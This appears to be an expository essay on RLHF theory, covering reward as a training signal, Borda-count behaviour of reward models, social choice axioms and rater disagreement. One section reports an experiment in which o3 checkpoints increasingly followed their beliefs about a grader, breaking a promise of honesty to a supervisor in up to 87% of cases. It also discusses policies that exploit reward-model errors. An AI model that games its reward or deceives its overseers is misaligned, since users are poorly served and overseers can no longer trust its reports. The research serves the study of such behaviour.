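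Decision theorists have long known that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who uses it properly. This result concerns information about facts and takes the agent's values as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the framework to agents who refine their values and prove a corresponding theorem. The theorem gives a more general reason for letting an agent keep learning about values, though in practice a question is worth asking only if the benefit outweighs the burden of asking it.

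Standard RLHF has no counterpart to P(θ | h). A reward model can give the same score of 0 to a response that is certainly mediocre and to one that might be very good or very bad. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) observe in *AssistanceZero* that training a model to produce highly rated single replies gives it little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goal and discourages it from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

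### Does a policy pursue the reward it trains on?

The argument assumes, without stating it, that training a policy on a reward gives it that reward as its goal. Turner (2022) rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward.

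His reason is the way the algorithms work. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the policy produces a response y, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters by

step size × r(y) × (the direction that raises log π(y)).

The reward only scales the change to the policy's weights during training. The policy does not take the reward as an input, and after training it runs without the reward model. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computation produced the response. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing trash and cans at the time, so the reward strengthens that processing without automatically creating a desire for button presses.

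Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want other things. Selection for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

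Some algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent explores every option thoroughly, and Turner thinks they are irrelevant to real systems. For example, a person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding but never try it, so the reward never shapes their behaviour.

The forum post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state that an agent acts to bring about from a metric that measures its success. The two differ in a system that stops training before release. Developers use the reward as a metric during training, but after release the system acts only on whatever dispositions it has acquired.

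This argument shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, but it is weaker as a prediction about language models. A sceptical commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but points out that developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and says he has not analysed what happens when a language model is pretrained first. He also allows that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would help with all of them. Both conditions apply to current language models, which are pretrained on text that discusses reward models and then trained with reinforcement learning on many different tasks.

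### Evidence from a frontier training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They use "grader" for any process that scores a model's outputs, and call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition is wider than Turner's because it covers both models that value reward itself and models that seek high scores to serve some other aim.

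To change what a model believed about its grader, the researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If the copies' coding styles differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader over the users.

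The documents had to describe the grader and users as having opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that switched styles might have been trying to please users. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

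They then applied it to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
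|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues tested models on 14 coding evaluations. In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference from the grader's. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, and the effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership.

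On the early version, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its usual rate, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate. The team suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest overall. The experiment also differs from RLHF because the documents described an automatic code grader, not a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The team expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting, and say that their measurements hold only for the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they did not measure that.

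Even so, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Turner's account of how reward works may still be correct, since reward will also strengthen thoughts about the grader if they help produce high-scoring answers.

Neither account supports the argument for RLHF. A reward-seeking policy aims at the fitted reward, or at what it believes the fitted reward to be, and will exploit that reward's errors. A policy made of reinforced habits aims at things that happened to accompany high scores. A policy could also aim at the latent objective, but Højmark and colleagues point out that training may be unable to distinguish it from a reward-seeker. The two produce the same responses and get the same scores when the reward is right, and the reward-seeker scores higher when the reward is wrong. The scores therefore never favour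 the policy that developers want. If training produces that policy anyway, the cause is something else, such as the starting model or the order of the training tasks.

### Repeated rounds and ensembles

One reply is that developers can keep refitting the reward model, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. The new comparisons can cover the current policy's responses, where errors in the reward do the most damage. Over many rounds, the developers and the model together begin to resemble a value-learning agent, whose aim stays fixed while its estimate of what people want improves.

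However, the learning happens between rounds, and the developers decide what to ask. In the shared-drive example, the policy might delete important files until a rater saw the result and marked it down. The next version would be more careful, but the policy never had a reason to find out what the user wanted. More rounds also don't correct errors that all raters share, such as mistaking confidence for accuracy.

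Developers can also train an ensemble, which is several reward models fitted to the same data with different random starting points or different samples of the comparisons, and lower the score where the models disagree. Suppose four out of five models score the deletion at 1 and the fifth at −10. Their average is −1.2 and their minimum is −10, and either score is low enough that the policy leaves the files alone. This corrects the overconfidence of a single estimate. But if the only candidates are X and Y, the policy still cannot get the 0.3 that comes from asking. The models also disagree mainly where data are scarce. With plenty of comparisons, five networks built on the same false assumption about raters can all give the same wrong score.

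### Rewarding a model for asking

A better reply is to let the policy ask clarifying questions and reward it when they help. If raters see that a question would lead to a better result, they can prefer it to both X and Y. A fixed reward can then score the question at 0.3, and an ordinary policy will ask it without having to calculate probabilities over objectives. Someone who cares only about behaviour could then say there is no difference worth discussing.

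The difference shows up in new situations. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 1 instead of 0.5, because the user is asleep and the job is urgent. The value-learning agent calculates that asking has an expected payoff of −0.2, so it leaves the files alone. A policy that has learned to ask before deleting files will do the same only if its training taught it when a question is worth asking. A rater who compares single replies can reward a question for seeming thoughtful, but seldom sees whether the answer helped.

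Training on whole interactions would supply that information, and Laidlaw and colleagues did this in an assistance game. They rely on a result from a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. The paper shows that if the human's way of acting is fixed, finding the assistant's best strategy is a single-agent planning problem in which the human's goal is a hidden part of the state.

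The game is set in a small version of Minecraft, where a person builds a house from blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The players share a reward of +1 for each correct block placed or removed, and −1 for each incorrect one. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version of PPO built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, the team's own method, trains a network to predict both the goal and the human's next action, and uses the predictions to plan ahead. Its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions a simulated human took from about 200 to 158. It did just as well when the team switched off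 the planning after training. A network can therefore act sensibly under uncertainty about a goal without searching explicitly each time, at least on the kind of task it trained on.

Real players rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player removed one or two misplaced ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, which they found hard to apply to the game because judging one small movement in isolation makes little sense. The experiment therefore shows that a large assistance game is workable, but not that it produces better assistants than RLHF does.

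It also tested rater models. One simulated human was trained with a form of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind Bradley–Terry. This model predicted real players' actions far worse than models that had learned from recordings of people. It also built much faster, completing 96% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for the human subjects. The best simulated humans for training an assistant combined imitation of the recordings with some planning towards the goal. Moving blocks is very different from comparing two paragraphs, so this result is little evidence of how large the error is in RLHF. But it does show that an assistance game needs a realistic model of people, which the assumption of noisy rationality may not provide.

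Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method could work for chatbots. Developers would collect written descriptions of tasks and have one language model play a user with one of those tasks. The assistant would converse with this user without seeing the description. A second language model, which could see the description, would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would therefore have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it. The assistant would learn to be uncertain about which description applied, but its reward would still be a language model's judgment based on a written text. If the descriptions left out something that users care about, or the judge made systematic mistakes, the assistant could not increase its reward by asking the user questions to correct the problem.

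## Hidden context and the voting rule that reward models apply

The argument that RLHF gives an AI people's own goals relied on the premise that fitting a reward model to enough choices recovers what raters value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that when raters' choices depend on something missing from the data, the fitted scores rank responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. This ranking follows from minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers use the rule without choosing it, and many may not know that they do.

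### Utility with a missing variable

Siththaranjan and colleagues write a rater's utility for response a as u(a, z), where z stands for everything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. Given z, the rater picks the response with the higher utility, or flips a coin if the two are equal. The share of votes for a over b is therefore the share of cases in which z makes a the better response (plus half of any ties). This covers four situations that researchers had mostly studied separately:

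- Raters have different tastes or values, and z is the rater's identity.
- Raters apply different standards. In a dataset from Anthropic, some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and z is the question the rater was answering.
- The rater knows something that the data omit, such as the date.
- The rater makes mistakes, and z is a random error in how they perceive each response.

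The Gumbel errors behind the Bradley–Terry model are one such z, so the usual rater model is a special case of hidden context. Problems arise when z is a more systematic variable, such as a rater's income.

Whether context is hidden also depends on what the reward model can infer from the text. In the Anthropic data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke a harmful answer, while most in the helpfulness half were innocent requests. Reward models trained on both halves learned to distinguish the prompts and apply the right standard to each. To hide the standard properly, Siththaranjan and colleagues had to relabel half the data by the opposite standard, using GPT-3.5 as the rater. Pooling two standards is therefore less risky when the prompt indicates which one applies, but prompts seldom indicate a rater's income or taste.

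### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the average probability that raters prefer it to the other responses. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them. Ordering the candidates by total points gives the same result as ordering them by this average probability.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each response that can take any value. Under these conditions, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

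The proof uses the slope of the loss. For a single pair, the slope is the predicted share of votes minus the actual share. Changing the score of response a affects every pair that includes a, so the slope is then the sum of these differences. It must be zero at the minimum, which gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c, and p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. The fit may get every individual vote share wrong, but each response's average predicted win rate has to equal its actual one, which is its Borda count.

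It remains to show that a higher score goes with a higher average. Add to both sides a comparison of a with itself, counted as half a win. The left side is now the same function of the score for every response, and it rises as the score rises. The response with the higher score must therefore have the higher Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues include the self-comparison in their Borda counts, which changes the numbers slightly but not the order.)

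Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the win-rate matching rule back to Zermelo's chess ratings. Zermelo and several of those who rediscovered the rule assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The rule matters more when the model is wrong, because no set of scores can then match all the votes and the fit has to compromise between them.

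Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, and option 1 is the best on average. But half the time option 1 is worth nothing and loses to almost everything, so its Borda count is only 0.55, lower than the 0.6 of option 0.5. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

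### A majority with little at stake

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers which responses they find helpful, including responses about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer responses about other topics.

Suppose that information about the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. The average gain is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But the response that mentions it gets only 20% of the votes, so its fitted score is lower than the other response's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The difference would be the same if the students who need the grant gained 20,000 instead of 20.

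With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The developers could fix this case by giving the reward model each student's family income, so that it could score the response differently for the two groups. But they would have to know that income mattered and be willing to collect it.

### A winner that most raters rank below another option

With three or more options, the fitted scores can also go against the majority. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people choosing between blue, red and green.)

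A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count (its average vote share) is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for a Borda count of 0.7. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, for a Borda count of 0.2. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Actual share of votes | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
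| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

None of the predicted shares is right, but their average for each response is correct, which for A is 60%. B ranks first, although most raters think A is the best of the three. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that produces A and B equally often, the best policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

If we remove C from the data, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody thought C was the best response. C affected the result only because B beats it unanimously and A doesn't.

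This example violates two principles from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Majority consistency* requires an option to win if more than half of the voters rank it first. *Condorcet consistency* requires an option to win if it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A loses even though it meets both conditions.

A would need more support to win. If s is the share of raters in the first group, A's Borda count is s and B's is 1 − s/2, so A leads only when s is above two-thirds. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove more generally that if one group's share of the data exceeds a certain threshold, the fitted scores follow that group's ranking, whatever the other raters prefer. Their formula also gives a threshold of two-thirds for the group that favours A.

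Lin and Brown also trained a reward model on comparisons from simulated robots, with one group of users supplying ten times as much data as the others. The reward model overrated the behavior that this group wanted. Every group preferred safe behavior to unsafe behavior, and the model still scored safe behavior higher. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, a reward model preserves such shared preferences.

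### When the order matches average utility

Hidden context sometimes leaves the order of responses intact. A response's residual is the difference between a rater's utility for it and its average utility over all values of z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put responses in order of average utility if the residuals are independent between responses, have the same distribution for each one, and meet a mild condition on the shape of that distribution, which bell curves and uniform distributions both satisfy. Random rating errors of the same typical size for every response therefore do not change the order once there are enough comparisons, whether or not the errors are logistic.

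The Pell Grant case fails this condition because the response about the grant has residuals of −4.2 and 16.8, while a response that is worth the same to everyone has residuals of 0. Differences in taste often fail it too, because some responses divide people more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the order is wrong even though most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility.

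| Response | Utility to raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| b | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

The raters who get 1 from b are among those who get 0 from a. In every pair, most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility: 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Yet b gets the highest score, because it beats c by a wider margin than a does.

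No other way of processing the votes can solve the problem in general. Suppose everyone values response a at 0, but raters disagree about response b. In one population, half the raters value b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the raters prefer b, so any method that learns only from comparisons must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one.

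Unlike these raters, who never make mistakes, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model make mistakes at a rate that depends on the gap in utility. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this extra information is not enough to recover the average gap, even with two raters who both follow the model exactly. For example, a pooled vote of 60% for a response could come from two raters who each have a gap of 0.405, or from one with a gap of 6.9 and another with a gap of −1.38, who vote for it 99.9% and 20.1% of the time. The average gap is 0.405 in the first case and 2.76 in the second. The paper proves that, for any method, some pair of raters makes the error in the estimated average as large as you like.

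Theorists have since put bounds on how much this can reduce average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each response. It is meant to detect hidden context, and the impossibility result still applies to it.

### Each rater contributes a percentile

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that explains these examples. For each value of z, a response has a percentile rank by utility among all the responses. Its Borda count is the average of these percentiles over z, while its average utility is the average of the utilities themselves.

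Percentiles compress differences between extreme values. If a rater's utilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response worth 0 is at the 50th percentile, one worth 2 is at about the 98th, and one worth 4 is just short of the 100th. Going from 0 to 2 adds about 48 percentile points, but going from 2 to 4 adds only about 2.

Suppose all raters have utilities of this kind. One response is worth 4 to half of them and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1.5. Another is worth 0.5 to everyone. The divisive response has three times the average utility of the other, but the reward model scores it lower because its average percentile is 58, compared with 69 for the other.

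This can be a safeguard as well as a fault, because with percentiles no rater gains influence by caring more. A rule that followed average utility would serve the low-income students in the Pell Grant case, but it would also give great influence to a small group with very intense preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### The incentive to misreport

Raters can gain influence by voting dishonestly, even though they can't gain it by caring more. In the example with A, B and C, the raters who favor A could claim to prefer C to B. If they all did, B's Borda count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. Only about a third of them would need to lie, because B drops below A once more than 20% of all raters vote for C over B.

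Such a rater would compare a good answer with a worse one, neither of them their favorite, and mark the worse one as better. The false label would raise their favorite's rank, but it would also train the reward model on a false judgment of quality.

Economists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can also manipulate any other rule that always picks one winner from three or more options, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator or prevents some options from ever winning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews the theorem among other classical results and lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

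How much strategic voting matters depends on who the raters are. A paid contractor who sees one random pair at a time usually has no stake in the result and doesn't know the other options. Customers whose feedback trains the product they use have more reason to vote strategically, and an organised group could coordinate its votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from voting theory and did not test whether real raters respond to it.

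### The score depends on which responses are compared

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences between elections and RLHF affect what the classical results of social choice theory mean for RLHF. One difference is that an election has a short, known list of candidates, while RLHF developers generate the candidates themselves, usually by sampling from a language model.

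Halpern and colleagues prove an amended version of the theorem for pairs in which both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which comparisons with common responses count for more than comparisons with rare ones. If the responses come from the starting policy, a high score means that raters tend to prefer the response to what that policy usually produces. A different starting policy could lead to a different ranking, even with the same raters.

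If some pairs never appear, even the weighted version can fail. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with groups of raters whose majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups have the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), then two-thirds of raters prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. With equal data on all three pairs, the fitted scores are equal. Without comparisons of a with c, the fit puts a above b and b above c, so a scores 1.39 higher than c, although two-thirds of raters prefer c. Leaving out a different pair would make b or c the winner.

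Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. In the example with A, B and C, every rater ranks C immediately below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Adding C moved B ahead of A. With eight such paraphrases instead of one, A would need the support of more than 90% of raters to win.

Adding equally good paraphrases of a response can also change the order. In the example with A, B and C, B leads. Adding three paraphrases of A that raters find neither better nor worse than the original changes A's Borda count to 0.54 and B's to 0.52, which puts A ahead. B got much of its original score from beating C, and that comparison now counts for less.

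Language models often produce near-duplicates because they tend to give the same few answers in different wordings. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response barely changes any score, and they prove that the standard fit does not meet this definition. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so that responses in a crowded region count for less. They prove that this weighted fit is robust.

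They also tested it on responses to a single prompt, with language models as the raters. Adding near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on a good measure of how similar two responses are. A measure based on wording might count two medical answers as duplicates when they differ only in the dose.

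### One vote per pair

The theorem assumes that the vote shares are known exactly, which takes many raters per pair. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many principles of voting. They answer that developers usually collect at most one label per pair, so each vote share in the data is 0% or 100%. A response that wins all its comparisons then has the highest possible Borda count and gets the top score, which makes the fit Condorcet consistent.

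This is true of the recorded labels, but each "majority" in such a dataset is one person. If a different random rater labels each pair in the earlier example of A, B and C, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B always beats C, so it comes first whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. The reward model is therefore more likely to favor B than A, although 60% of raters rank A first.

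Adding more responses doesn't solve this. If a response is compared with hundreds of others, and a random rater judges each pair, the fraction of comparisons it wins will be close to its average probability of winning, which is its Borda count among all raters. The result Xiao and colleagues prove is therefore compatible with the Borda theorem and gives little reassurance about what most raters prefer.

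Their other proposal is to have several people label each pair and replace their votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many rivals each one beats in a majority vote (the Copeland rule), which puts A first. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems already take majority votes this way.

A small panel doesn't reliably reflect the majority, though. With five random raters, the panel prefers A to B only 68% of the time. Taking a majority vote also discards information about how divided the raters are, since it treats a 51% preference like a 99% preference. It doesn't help in the Pell Grant case either, because the problem there comes from following the majority.

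### Scores that cannot vary freely

The remaining assumption is that each response can have any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them.

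The Bradley–Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality, the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The proof covers any convex loss of the usual kind, so replacing the logistic loss with another of these would not help. The ordinary Borda count never violates Pareto optimality.

In a version of their example, responses have two features, detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has none. Of the raters, 70% like both features but care four times as much about warmth as about detail, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other 30% dislike detail and are indifferent to warmth, so they rank them c, b, a. The fit gives detail a weight of about 0.58 and warmth a weight of 0, because scores based on detail alone match the votes as well as any scores can.

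The full example also includes near-copies of a and b, and a response c′ that has slightly less detail than c and slightly more warmth, with the gain in warmth half the size of the loss in detail. The majority prefers c′ because the added warmth matters more to them than the lost detail, and the minority prefers it because it has less detail. Although all raters prefer c′, the fitted model scores it below c, because the model uses one set of weights for every pair and comparisons between very different responses largely determine those weights.

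Most reward models are more flexible than the linear model, since training usually adjusts the features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case, but they report that later work extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The example shows that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, but not how often this happens.

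Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They propose a different rule that satisfies both Pareto optimality and *pairwise majority consistency*, the requirement to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority votes form a ranking that the features allow. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the responses for which some set of weights can produce the ranking so far without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most rivals in majority votes.

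*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm with similar aims. On both synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm's rankings violated the two principles less often than those of a linear Bradley–Terry model.

### Borda as a compromise

One reason to accept the Borda count is that pairwise comparisons leave few alternatives. Most familiar voting rules need more information. For example, a rule that counts first choices can't be computed from pairwise vote shares. Two raters with the rankings b, a, c and c, a, b split evenly on every pair, and so do two raters with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, but the first choices are b and c in one case and a and c in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count and versions that produce the same order can be computed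 from pairwise vote shares. The Copeland rule can also be computed from them, but it counts pairwise victories instead of awarding points by rank.

The Borda count also tends to choose responses that are widely acceptable. In the example with A, B and C, 40% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. If each rater's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 to them, the average utilities are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. These are exactly twice the Borda counts, so B is the best choice on average. Whenever all raters have evenly spaced utilities over the same range, the Borda winner has the highest average utility, so someone who cares about average utility should want it to win even if a majority prefers another response.

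Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency to favor broadly acceptable options and note the classic complaint that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. A chatbot trained this way might avoid any style that some people love and others hate.

The rule also does not reliably find a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a case where the compromise has the highest total utility and still loses. In a version with three users, two value response A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. The third values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. C is worth 2.7 in total, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B. But A beats C by two votes to one, and its Borda count is 0.67 to C's 0.5. The reward model therefore ranks A, which is useless to the third user, above C, which all three users find nearly as good as their favorite.

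## How well one reward model serves raters who disagree

How much the voting rule matters depends on how often raters disagree and why. If most disagreements are mistakes, collecting more votes on each pair will correct them. But if raters want different things, a single score has to favor some raters over others.

### How often raters disagree, and why

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is fairly typical. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had labelled none of the training data, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the rate was 72%. The researchers on that project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so careless contractors are probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The rate also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *RMB* (2024),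 a benchmark for reward models, raters agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

The rate at which raters agree doesn't show why they disagree. Agreement would be about 73% if all raters wanted the same thing but each picked the worse response 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but 16% of raters had the opposite taste. Having raters judge the same pairs twice would separate the two cases, because the error-prone raters would contradict themselves on 27% of pairs and the others never would.

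To study pairs on which raters disagreed, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets published with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. The published version of HelpSteer2 had excluded the pairs with high disagreement.

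The team then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. The most common were these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

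Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes, not their mistakes. They base this on their own reading of the pairs, and when three of them labelled the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, so many disagreements about length would be hard to explain as mistakes.

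They also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on this data and found that the score gap was no smaller on disputed pairs. Given one pair with strong disagreement and one with high agreement, the reward model gave the disputed pair the smaller gap 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. These models learned from majority labels, which don't record how divided the raters were. Training on every individual vote didn't help, though in principle the log loss should then push the gap on an evenly split pair towards 0. Perhaps 10,000 pairs are too few for a network to learn which features people disagree about.

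Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't solve this. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In five of the six cases where one model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, the judge marked that response as the loser. Six cases is very few, but they suggest one way training could discourage a model from asking.

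### Why a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters does not fit the formula

Suppose from here on that every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with β = 1, but that utilities differ between raters. Half of the raters value responses a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half value all three equally.

Among the raters who care, 88% choose a over b, 88% choose b over c, and 98% choose a over c. The others split evenly on every pair. Pooling these two equal groups gives 69%, 69% and 74%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, the first two percentages imply that 83% choose a over c. No single set of scores can therefore produce all three pooled votes, even though each rater fits the formula.

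The indifferent raters keep every pooled vote below 75%, however large the gap is for everyone else. More generally, an average of different logistic curves is not a logistic curve. The best-fitting scores here are 0.63 apart, while the average utilities are 1 apart. The order is still right, but it will be wrong in some other populations.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user and ask how much real users lose when a policy serves this one. They measure the loss by distortion, the ratio

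best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

taken for the population where it is worst. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the policy delivers only half the average utility it could have delivered.

Every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and all raters have the same β. At β = 5, for example, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. If utilities could be arbitrarily large, comparisons alone would put no limit on the error in an estimated average gap, but restricting their range makes it possible to bound the ratio.

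Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives one comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. At β = 5 this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population whose votes contain no information about which response is best on average. Take β = 5 and many possible responses. A minority of 20% values response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for a, and the majority votes against it 62% of the time, so a wins about half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, because nobody has a preference between them. Response a has an average utility of 0.2 and every other response has 0.08, but the votes look the same as if every rater were indifferent between all the responses. Any method can do no better than picking at random,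 and with many responses it will almost never pick a.

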